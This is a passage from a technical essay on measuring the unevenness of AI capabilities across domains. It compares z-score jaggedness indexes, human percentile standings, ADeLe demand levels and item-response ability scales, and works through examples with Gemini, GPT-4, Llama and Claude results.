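Morris and colleagues illustrate the index with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for American school students, with one point per question. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Humans average 6.24 questions on AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

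| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Mean z-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, score | 13.20 of 15 | 41% | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, z-score | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, score | 14.25 of 15 | 75% | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro, z-score | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AIME z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 and the ARC z-score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. With two domains, $J$ is half the distance between the z-scores, which is half of 3.01, or 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of 1.82, or 0.91, for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper describes this change of −0.60 as Gemini's capabilities "becoming smoother", because the model improved more in visual reasoning than in mathematics.

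The paper uses this example to illustrate the method. It does not endorse the two benchmarks and leaves measuring real jaggedness to future research. The example can still be tested on other scales. In percentages, the scores rose from 88% and 41% to 95% and 75%.

| Measure of spread | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaggedness index J | 1.50 | 0.91 | narrower |
| Gap in percentage points | 47 | 20 | narrower |
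| Gap in log-odds | 2.36 | 1.85 | narrower |
| ARC error rate as a multiple of the AIME error rate | 4.9 | 5.0 | about the same |

The gap narrows on most scales because ARC-AGI-1 rose by 34 points and AIME by only 7. To cancel the narrowing, a scale would have to count a point near the top of AIME almost five times as much as a point on ARC-AGI-1. Measuring the proportional fall in errors has this effect. The error rate fell from 12% to 5% on AIME and from 59% to 25% on ARC-AGI-1, a cut of slightly more than half in both cases, so by this measure the two domains improved about equally.

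### A perfect system is not smooth

A system that answered every question on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, giving a $J$ of 0.47, about half that of Gemini 3 Pro. A system that got everything wrong would have a $J$ of 0.52. Neither value is zero because the same percentage on both tests gives different z-scores. The average contestant solves 42% of the AIME questions, while the average person in the ARC sample solves 64% of the puzzles.

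A system with a perfect ARC score would have a $J$ of zero only if it scored 78% on AIME. If it then learned to solve the remaining AIME questions and lost nothing elsewhere, its $J$ would rise to 0.47, making it more jagged by this index.

This partly follows from the definition. If smooth means shaped like the human average, a system with no weaknesses has an unusual shape, since people do have weaknesses. But the particular value of 0.47 depends on the two tests' maximum scores, because the z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 are the highest possible. On a harder contest, the system might score five standard deviations above the contestants, and on harder puzzles it might do the same against the other group.

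Individual people are uneven too, so their $J$ values help in judging whether a system's $J$ is large. If people's z-scores on two tests follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, their $J$ would average 0.40, about the same as the perfect system's. Roughly one person in 14 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and about one in 400 at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures assume that the same population took both tests, which was not true in the Gemini example.

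### What clipping does

Morris and colleagues clip the z-scores because AI systems can be so far beyond people at some tasks that a single domain would dominate the standard deviation across domains. Clipping also handles tasks that no human can do. The human mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so any success by the model gives an infinite z-score, which a limit of 3 reduces to 3.

The limit does not affect the Gemini example, because the possible z-scores range only from −1.78 to 2.50 on AIME and from −2.82 to 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. It matters on tests where human scores cluster well below the maximum. The hypothetical example below follows a leading and a lagging domain over three dates.

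| | Leader's z-score | Laggard's z-score | J without clipping | J with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First date | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second date | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Third date | 8 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |

Both domains gain two standard deviations between the first two dates, so the distance between them stays the same. The clipped index still falls by a third, because it doesn't count the leader's gain beyond 3. By the third date the leader is further ahead, but the clipped index is zero, and it will stay at zero even if the leader's z-score rises to 80.

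Clipping counts every score above the limit as equal to the limit. Once the leading domain passes the limit, its further gains don't count, so every gain by the lagging domain lowers $J$ until it reaches the limit too. After that, further gains in either domain leave $J$ unchanged. A fall in the clipped index is therefore weak evidence of convergence unless the leading domain is still below the limit at both dates.

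Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest setting it at the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which on a bell curve are z-scores of 2.3 and 3.1. On the second date in the table, $J$ would be 0.65 with the lower ceiling and 1.05 with the higher one. Clipping is also somewhat at odds with their proposal to treat large changes in $J$ as an early warning for safety, because a clipped index would not change if a system's hacking ability rose from that of the best human in a thousand to far beyond any human's.

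They also mention an alternative, the *median absolute deviation*, without working it through. It is the median distance of the z-scores from their own median. For five domains with z-scores of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 8, the median is 1, the distances are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 7, and the median absolute deviation is 0.5. The standard deviation is 2.94 without clipping and 1.03 with z-scores clipped at 3. If the last z-score were 80 instead of 8, the median absolute deviation would still be 0.5.

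This measure needs no arbitrary limit, but a single domain cannot disturb it, so it also misses a dangerous spike in just one domain. It is zero if more than half the domains have the same z-score, whatever the other scores are. With only two domains it equals the standard deviation, so it would give the same 1.50 and 0.91 for the two Gemini models.

### Which people, and how they took the test

Contestants qualify for AIME through an earlier competition, and in recent years roughly the top 13–15% of those who took its senior paper qualified. The ARC figures come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which recruited adults aged 18 to 77 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A z-score of 2 would therefore mean performance far above that of talented teenagers on AIME, but far above that of typical online workers on ARC-AGI-1. Morris and colleagues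 label the AIME group as experts, but the index still subtracts one z-score from the other as if both had the same unit.

Using one population for both tests would change the results a good deal. To take invented figures, suppose that ordinary adults averaged half a question right on AIME, with a standard deviation of half a question, or that puzzle specialists averaged 90% on ARC-AGI-1, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

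| Reference group | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants for AIME, online workers for ARC (as published) | 1.50 | 0.91 | narrower |
| Specialists for both, limit of 3 | 2.49 | 1.89 | narrower |
| Ordinary adults for both, limit of 3 | 2.01 | 1.26 | narrower |
| Ordinary adults for both, no limit | 13.21 | 13.51 | wider |

With ordinary adults as the reference, the AIME z-scores are 25.4 and 27.5. The gain of about one question equals about two standard deviations, more than the 34-point gain on ARC-AGI-1, so the gap widens. Clipping z-scores at 3 reduces both AIME values to 3, and the gap narrows again. Whether the gap widens or narrows therefore depends on a limit meant only to reduce the effect of outliers.

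Another problem is that the standard deviation for ARC-AGI-1 measures how much the puzzles vary in difficulty, while the formula calls for the variation between people. LeGris and colleagues computed the share of participants who solved each of the 400 puzzles and reported that those shares have a mean of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

Their other results show that 33.8% of the participants who tried the puzzles in this set solved every one they attempted, and 16.7% solved none. The standard deviation between people must therefore be at least 33 points, whatever the rest scored. Some of that spread is luck, since most participants tried only five puzzles. With 33 points in place of 22.8, $J$ would be 1.35 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the change between them would shrink from −0.60 to −0.37.

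The paper translates the z-score of −1.02 into roughly the bottom 16% of people by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The same figures make that ranking doubtful, because more than 16% of the participants solved nothing, so a score of 41% would have beaten all of them and presumably some others.

The human baseline also depends on how people take the test. LeGris and colleagues allowed three attempts per puzzle, and the average score was 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. Standardizing with the mean and standard deviation after one, two or three attempts would give Gemini 3 Pro a $J$ of 0.56, 0.83 or 0.91, respectively. About a quarter of the participants also left before finishing. The three-attempt average could range from 55.9%, if they would have failed the remaining puzzles, to 68.9%, if they would have solved them.

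LeGris and colleagues warn against treating any such average as a universal measure of human ability. The average reflects how paid online workers perform at a given rate of pay, and higher rewards for correct answers might have raised it. They distinguish this performance from competence, meaning whether people can solve the puzzles at all. For 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried found the solution. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 75% is 117% of the average person's score but 76% of the share solved by at least one person, so it is above or below the human level depending on the baseline.

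Few tests suit everyone, which makes it hard to standardize two tests against the same people. According to *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most people score near-perfectly on abstract puzzles like those of ARC-AGI and close to chance on science questions like those of GPQA, while many models do the reverse. "Near-perfectly" seems too strong for ARC-AGI-1, where the human average is 64.2%. Still, when nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds on a test, the human standard deviation is close to zero, and a difference of one or two questions becomes a very large z-score.

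## Human percentile standing

Unlike a z-score, a percentile needs no human standard deviation, only a count of people. A system's *human percentile standing* in a domain is the share of a stated human population that it outperforms there. If $F_i(x)$ is the fraction of that population scoring below $x$ in domain $i$, a system that scores $x_i$ has the standing

$$P_i = 100 \times F_i(x_i)$$

The *percentile gap* between two domains is the difference between a system's percentile standings in them, $G_{ij} = P_i - P_j$. A system that outperforms 90% of adults at algebra and 35% at reading clocks has a percentile gap of 55 points.

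### One scale instead of many

Anyone who scores below the system still scores below it after an increasing rescaling of the test, so $F_i$ counts the same people and $P_i$ does not change. For example, tripling a benchmark's length by adding tasks that everyone solves turns a score of $s$ per cent into $(s + 200)/3$ per cent. A system at 50% moves to 83%, and people at 40% and 60% move to 80% and 87%, so the system still ranks between them.

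The ranking of domains by human percentile stays the same even if every domain's scores are rescaled differently, whereas raw scores can't show which domain leads after such a change. An analyst comparing ten domains by percentile therefore has one unknown scale to worry about instead of ten, which is how much capability a percentile point represents at different levels between 0 and 100.

Converting scores to another scale doesn't change percentiles, but changing the test can. Replacing algebra questions with geometry, or halving the time limit, can change how people rank and therefore the system's percentile.

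### The Gemini example in percentiles

If human scores follow a bell curve, the z-scores in Google DeepMind's Gemini example convert directly into percentiles.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Standing on AIME 2025 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| Standing on ARC-AGI-1 | 15.4 | 68.2 |
| Percentile gap | 82 | 31 |

The gap shrinks by 51 points, almost entirely because Gemini 3 Pro passed the middle of the human range on ARC-AGI-1, where human scores cluster most tightly. On a bell curve, a gain of one standard deviation lifts a system from the 31st to the 69th percentile if it starts half a standard deviation below the mean, but only from the 97.7th to the 99.9th if it starts two above. A percentile gap therefore changes fastest when one of the domains is moving through the middle of the human range, shrinking if that domain is the weaker one and growing if it is the stronger.

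The bell curve ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro too low on ARC-AGI-1 and Gemini 3 Pro slightly too high. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, and the 33.8% of participants who solved every puzzle they tried did better, so it beats at most 66.2% of participants. A perfect score would also beat only 66.2% and tie with the rest. Counting half of the ties as wins would put a perfect score at the 83rd percentile, so the treatment of ties alone can shift the gap by 17 points.

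### What a percentile point is worth

The 99th and 99.99th percentiles are about one point apart, as are the 50th and 51st. But one person in 100 does better than a system at the 99th percentile, compared with only one in 10,000 at the 99.99th.

In this invented case, domain A rises from the 90th percentile to the 99.9th while domain B rises from the 50th to the 80th.

| Measure of the gap between A and B | Earlier date | Later date | Spread |
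|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile points | 40 | 19.9 | narrower |
| Z-scores, assuming a bell curve | 1.28 | 2.25 | wider |
| Odds of beating a random person, A's as a multiple of B's | 9 | 250 | wider |
| Share of people who do better, B's as a multiple of A's | 5 | 200 | wider |

The reversal theorem for rescaled scores therefore still applies, and the best scale still depends on the purpose. An employer choosing among 20 applicants would seldom find one above the 99th percentile, so differences above that level hardly matter and B has nearly caught up with A. A laboratory recruiting worldwide can find people at the 99.99th percentile, so for its purposes A's lead over B has grown.

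A sample of 1,000 people is also too small to distinguish the 99.95th percentile from the 99.99th, so any figure that high comes from an assumed curve, not a count. Once a system beats everyone tested, its percentile stays at 100 however much it improves, so any gain in a weaker domain narrows the measured gap. Clipping z-scores has the same effect, but with percentiles the best person in the sample sets the limit.

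### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A percentile standing also depends on who is in the comparison group, as with GPT-4's result on the American bar exam. OpenAI's 2023 technical report placed the model "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated exam, according to Tech Brew (2024). A separate paper reported a score of 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, a lawyer licensing test used by many American states. Passing marks range from 260 to 272, so that score would pass everywhere the exam is used. But examiners do not release results as percentiles, according to Fast Company Middle East, so any percentile is an estimate.

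Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's score came close to the 90th percentile under approximate conversions from the February sittings of the Illinois exam. Many February candidates failed the exam the previous July, and these repeat takers score much lower than the usual candidates. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) lists his estimates for other groups.

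| Comparison group | GPT-4's standing | Range across sections of the exam |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers, Illinois | about 90th | |
| July test-takers | 68th | 48th to 86th |
| All first-time test-takers | 62nd | 42nd to 79th |

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports Martínez as saying that the most accurate comparison is with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. Excluding those who failed lowers GPT-4's percentile. If a quarter of first-time candidates fail, for instance, a system that outscores 62% of all of them outscores (62 − 25) / 75, or about 49%, of those who pass. The same answers could then rank anywhere from about the 49th to the 90th percentile, depending on the comparison group.

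The gap between sections is much steadier. GPT-4's best and worst sections are 38 points apart against July candidates and 37 points apart against first-time candidates, because changing the group moved both standings by similar amounts. Mixing the groups changes the gap to 31 points when the best section is measured against first-time candidates and the worst against July candidates, and to 44 points the other way round. The Gemini example mixes groups far more drastically.

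Even with a larger sample, researchers would still have to choose a reference group. Romero and colleagues use the whole world population. They acknowledge that this includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, which may make the human level easier for AI to reach.

### ADeLe and the difficulty of tasks

ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels) grades tasks by how few people could do them, so its scale can extend beyond the best person tested. Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Of its 18 dimensions, eleven are cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two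 are atypicality (how unusual a task is) and volume, which tracks the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. The ADeLe Team fixes these dimensions in advance, partly because the factors that statistical studies extract change with the models in the sample.

For each dimension, a written rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five human annotators. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, so each additional level cuts the number of people who succeed by a factor of ten. The 99th percentile (one person in 100) therefore corresponds roughly to level 3, and the 99.99th (one in 10,000) to level 5.

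*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* measures a model's ability in one dimension using only the questions on which no other dimension has a higher level. It fits a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates at levels 1 to 5 and defines the ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B reached 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences, with 62% of the 3,785 relevant questions right. Repeating the test's 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower the model's average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Unlike a percentile or an ability fitted jointly with human tiers in an item-response model, this result does not depend on who else took the test.

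ADeLe's levels predict results well. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, a classifier that uses the levels ranked the first higher 84% of the time, and 75% of the time on benchmarks the classifier had not seen. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. This supports the levels as measures within each dimension, but it does not show that level 4 in reasoning equals level 4 in knowledge. The classifier is a random forest, which sorts questions by whether a level is above or below a cut-off, so stretching one dimension's levels would move the cut-offs without changing the predictions.

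### Tracking 21 models

A 2026 analysis plotted the ADeLe abilities of 21 language models against their release dates. It combined the 18 dimensions into ten groups and fitted a straight line to the best scores to date in each. These frontier scores rose in every group with no sign of a plateau, and the line fitted well in every group except attention. Every trend line has now passed level 5.

The analysis gives no statistic for the distance between groups, and the gap could be widening or narrowing while all the lines rise. If two groups follow straight lines, the gap between them changes at a constant rate, the difference between their slopes, until one overtakes the other. The most direct evidence on distance comes from a human marker, the estimated profile of a 13-to-14-year-old in roughly the top 20% on an international mathematics and science test. The frontier passed this marker between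 mid-2023 and mid-2024 in every group that allowed the comparison. The marker is set separately in each group, so the comparison does not assume that levels are equal across dimensions. It suggests that the groups were within about a year of each other at that point, but it cannot show whether they have since moved apart.

Abilities above 5 are extrapolations, since no question in the battery has a higher level. Beyond level 5, the curve is fitted only to an artificial point at level 20, where Zhou and colleagues assume zero success. If a model solves 90% of questions at level 4 and 80% at level 5, a logistic curve through those two results crosses 50% at level 6.7. If it solves 85% at level 5 instead, the curve crosses at 8.7. A difference of five points in the success rate adds two levels, which on ADeLe's scale means tasks that a hundred times fewer people can do. The assumption at level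 20 has little effect on either curve, because both already predict less than 1% success there.

Two features of the method probably make profiles look smoother than they are. First, the rule for selecting questions can count a failure against the wrong dimension. A model with ability 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences will probably fail a question at level 4 in the first and level 3 in the second because it lacks the natural science, but the failure counts against its formal science score and is left out of its natural science score. Second, the tracking analysis combines dimensions within a group by their harmonic mean, so two dimensions at 4 get the same score, 4, as one at 3 and one at 6. The battery is also text-only and allows no tools, so the profile leaves out computer use and visual puzzles.

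### Whether levels match across dimensions

Zhou and colleagues treat the levels as commensurate across dimensions because they apply the same rule of thumb to each one. The rule implies that the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of 10 with each extra level. It came from the knowledge scales, where the levels roughly follow stages of schooling and the share of people who complete each stage is known, and they then extended it to the other dimensions. Romero and colleagues tested the rule by using human results on school and cognitive tests to estimate this factor, called the *base*, for each dimension.

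| Dimension | Estimated base | Fall in the share of people who succeed, level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 10 | 10,000-fold |
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000,000-fold |
| Attention | 17.2 | about 87,000-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | about 670-fold |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | about 9-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | about 2.5-fold |

If these estimates are right, the same ADeLe level can mean a different standing relative to people in each dimension, and the trend in the spread can depend on the scale used. If knowledge and spatial reasoning each rose by one level a year, the gap between them would stay constant in ADeLe levels. Measured in powers of ten of people, knowledge would gain about 0.7 a year and spatial reasoning 0.1, so knowledge would pull away. Romero and colleagues report that, once they make the scales comparable, current AI stands higher in knowledge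 than in other dimensions.

These estimates are uncertain. Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to convert each sample's success rate into a worldwide one. They checked the method by having the models infer a full sample's results from a subgroup's. On a set of short reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On the international mathematics and science test, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated with the true rates at only 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated with the full results at about 0.83, so the adjustment made the ranking of questions on that test worse. The tests also contain few hard questions, and Romero and colleagues excluded every item that needed a picture. The very low base for spatial reasoning may therefore reflect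 a lack of hard spatial questions more than how people's abilities vary.

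## Ability estimates from item response theory

Human z-scores and percentiles require human results on every benchmark, but researchers have tested few or no people on most benchmarks. Item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams, needs only the results of the test-takers being compared. It estimates the test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together, so 60% on a hard test can count for more than 80% on an easy one. Epoch AI builds its capabilities index this way, with AI models as the test-takers.

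### The formula behind the index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the equation, and it also appears in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

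Because $\sigma$ reverses the log-odds conversion, a score $p$ on a benchmark with known slope and difficulty gives the model's capability directly:

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b} \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the slope is 1, a model that scores 27% (log-odds of −1) is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88% (log-odds of 2) is 2 units above it, so the models are 3 units apart. If the slope were 0.5, the same scores would put them 6 units apart.

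Slopes vary a good deal between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The rise from 27% to 88% corresponds to about 38 points of the index on WeirdML and 14 on ARC-AGI. A gain of 10 index points multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, wherever the model starts.

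### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but models tested on two benchmarks link the scales of those two. Suppose four models have each been tested on an easy benchmark E, a hard benchmark H, or both, and E has slope 1 and difficulty 0.

| Model | Score on E | Score on H | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| X | 27% | not tested | −1 |
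| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | not tested | 88% | 5 |

The scores on E give the capabilities of W, X and Y. W and Y are 2 units apart on E, and their log-odds on H (−3 and −1) are also 2 apart, so H has slope 1. Y scores 27% on H, which puts it one unit below H's difficulty. Since Y's capability is 2, H's difficulty is 3. Z is two units above that difficulty, at 5. The method therefore puts X and Z 6 units apart, even though they have no benchmark in common.

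The shared models determine both how much harder H is and how much ability a unit on H represents. If W had scored 12% on H instead of 5%, H would have slope 0.5 and difficulty 4, and Z would be at 8. This 7-point change in W's low score would increase the distance between X and Z from 6 units to 9.

Real data contain many such links. In scores published by Epoch AI, GPT-4o mini got 91% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition-style mathematics test. GPT-5 mini got 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test. OTIS Mock AIME therefore connects GSM8K to FrontierMath. Because there are more links than unknowns, no set of values matches every score exactly, so the method chooses the values that fit best overall. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark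 pairs.

The index now uses a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the floor or ceiling provide little information about a model's capability.

Two features of the method matter for the spread. It treats each benchmark as a single test item, however many questions the benchmark has, so splitting a benchmark in two would double its weight. A domain with many benchmarks therefore has more influence on the general scale, and Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The method also gives each model one capability for all domains, so any unevenness shows up only as prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which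 tests the ability to locate images geographically. (A principal components analysis of essentially the same data also finds a second dimension, on which models are good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.)

### The frontier's value on the index

The scale of the index is a convention. Epoch AI shifts and scales the fitted capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (released August 2025) scores 150. In the Rosetta Stone paper, the same models score 1.81 and 2.65.

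Claude Fable 5 has the highest score in a table that Epoch AI published in summer 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Globaia, a third-party dashboard that credits Epoch's method, reports a frontier value of 174 in November 2026. It attributes the score to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents as the company's most capable model for technical work. Epoch's summer table predates that model, and the trend of 14 points a year would have put the frontier at about 168 by November. The dashboard also gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 122, whereas Epoch's table gives 126.2 for that version and 121.9 for the June 2023 one. Because the figure of 174 is second-hand,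 subtracting 162.5 from it would mix two sets of estimates.

Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which also changes old scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier Epoch table and 153.1 in the summer table. Changes of that size are small compared with the intervals, but they are a reason to take every score in a comparison from the same fit.

### Why separate domain scales cannot be subtracted

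An analyst who wants a capability profile could fit the model separately to mathematics benchmarks and to coding benchmarks, then subtract one ability from the other. The result would be meaningless, because the equation does not determine where either scale starts or how large its units are. Adding a constant $\delta$ to every capability and every difficulty leaves their differences unchanged:

$$\alpha_b\big[(C_m + \delta) - (D_b + \delta)\big] = \alpha_b (C_m - D_b)$$

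Multiplying every capability and difficulty by a positive number $k$, while dividing every slope by $k$, has no effect either:

$$\frac{\alpha_b}{k}\,(kC_m - kD_b) = \alpha_b (C_m - D_b)$$

Each version predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark, so data cannot distinguish them. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. In a single fit, the choice of version is harmless because it only relabels the scale, as the move from 2.65 to 150 did for GPT-5. With two separate fits, the choice can change the direction of the gap.

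Suppose an old model has ability 1 in mathematics and a new one has ability 4, and the coding fit gives them 0 and 2. The table changes only the coding scale.

| Coding scale | Old model's coding ability | New model's coding ability | Distance from mathematics, old model | Distance from mathematics, new model | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first fitted | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | wider |
| Shifted up by 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | narrower |
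| Stretched by 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | narrower |
| Stretched by 1.5, then shifted up by 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | zero at both dates |

As long as ability rises in both domains, some version of the coding scale always makes the gap vanish at both dates.

Shifting or stretching a domain's scale does not change the ratios of gains on it. If a coding scale shows a gain of 4 units in one year and 2 in the next, the second gain is half the first on every shifted or stretched version. Each domain's scale can therefore show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but not how far the domain is from another.

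*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses this kind of scale. It fits separate abilities for science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and keeps each question's difficulty fixed from one half-year to the next so that a model's ability in a domain is comparable over time. No question belongs to two domains, so nothing connects the four scales. The paper also averages its prediction errors over the four domains, which counts a unit of science ability the same as a unit of coding ability.

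### The usual repairs and what they assume

Analysts can subtract one domain's ability estimate from another's if they add a rule that fixes each scale's zero point and unit. They cannot test such a rule against the data, and the usual rules partly determine the result in advance.

The most common rule in educational testing sets the average ability in each domain to 0 and the variance to 1. This assumes that models differ from one another as much in mathematics as in coding. Suppose three successive models had true abilities of 0, 2 and 4 in mathematics and 0, 1 and 2 in coding, in the same unit. The gap between the domains would grow from 0 to 2, but after standardization the abilities in both domains would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the gap would be zero for every model.

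In general, if the correlation between two standardized domains across models is $r$, the average squared gap between them is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(z_{m,1} - z_{m,2}\big)^2 = 2(1-r)$$

where $M$ is the number of models and $z_{m,1}$ and $z_{m,2}$ are model $m$'s standardized abilities. A correlation of 0.9 gives a typical gap of 0.45 and a correlation of 0.5 a typical gap of 1, however far apart the domains really are. Standardizing each year's models separately would have the same effect, so a falling spread would mean only that the domains had become more correlated.

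Another rule sets the average difficulty of each domain's benchmarks to 0 and their typical slope to 1. Epoch AI uses this rule for its general index, where it only fixes the scale's zero point and unit. Applied to each domain separately, it assumes that the average mathematics benchmark is as hard as the average coding benchmark. If a coding set contains benchmarks with difficulties of −1 and 1, and researchers add one with a difficulty of 6, the average rises to 2. The rule then subtracts 2 from every coding difficulty and ability to bring the average back to 0, so all models appear to get worse at coding relative to mathematics.

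A third option fixes two models at the same scores in every domain, much as the general index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The spread is then zero for both models by construction, but gaps between domains for later models still carry some information. Suppose the two anchor models and a later one have raw abilities of 1, 2 and 3 in mathematics and 0, 4 and 6 in coding. With the anchors at 130 and 150, the later model scores 170 in mathematics and 160 in coding.

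| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, pinned | 130 | 150 | 170 |
| Coding, pinned | 130 | 150 | 160 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The gap of 10 means that mathematics has advanced as far since GPT-5 as it did between the two anchors, while coding has advanced half as far. The gap does not show whether models are better at mathematics than at coding.

Pinning also makes scores in a domain depend on how strong the anchor models happened to be in it. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been unusually good at coding for its time, with a raw ability of 1 instead of 0, the gap between it and GPT-5 would be 3 raw units instead of 4. That gap would still count as 20 points, so the later model's coding score would rise from 160 to 163 with no change in its raw ability.

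Epoch AI scales its domain indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity to its general index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160, even if its own general score is only 155. The indexes therefore show how a model's profile differs from the typical profile for its general level.

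That makes the domain indexes useful for comparing models but unsuitable for tracking the spread at the frontier. Suppose a typical model with a general score of 140 gets 27% in mathematics and 12% in coding, and a typical model with a general score of 155 gets 88% and 38%. The gap has grown from 15 percentage points to 50, and from 1 to 2.5 in log-odds. But because both models are typical for their level, each has the same index in both domains. The item response model accounts for the slower progress in coding by giving the coding benchmark a lower slope, so the gap between the indexes stays at zero.

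### Human test-takers as the link

Human test results can link the ability scales of different domains without relying on the AI models being measured. If the same groups of people have taken both mathematics and coding benchmarks, a researcher can include them in the fit as extra test-takers and use their estimated abilities to align the two scales. This requires at least two groups because each scale has an arbitrary zero point and an arbitrary unit.

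For instance, suppose that average adults are at 0 and experts at 4 on a mathematics scale, and that they are at 10 and 12 on a coding scale. An AI system at 3 in mathematics and 11 in coding is three quarters of the way from average adult to expert in mathematics and halfway in coding, so the gap between the domains is a quarter of the distance from average to expert. Shifting or stretching either scale leaves that figure unchanged, because the human and AI scores on it all change together. This comparison depends on assuming that the step from average to expert is equally large in both domains, which is a convention, like treating one human standard deviation as the same amount of ability in every domain.

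The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human groups to a single-axis fit. With all 38 benchmarks included, average humans ranked above domain experts. To get a plausible order, the lab removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people but used to be hard for AI models, such as ARC-AGI and HellaSwag (a test of common sense). On the remaining technical and scientific benchmarks, average humans scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53.

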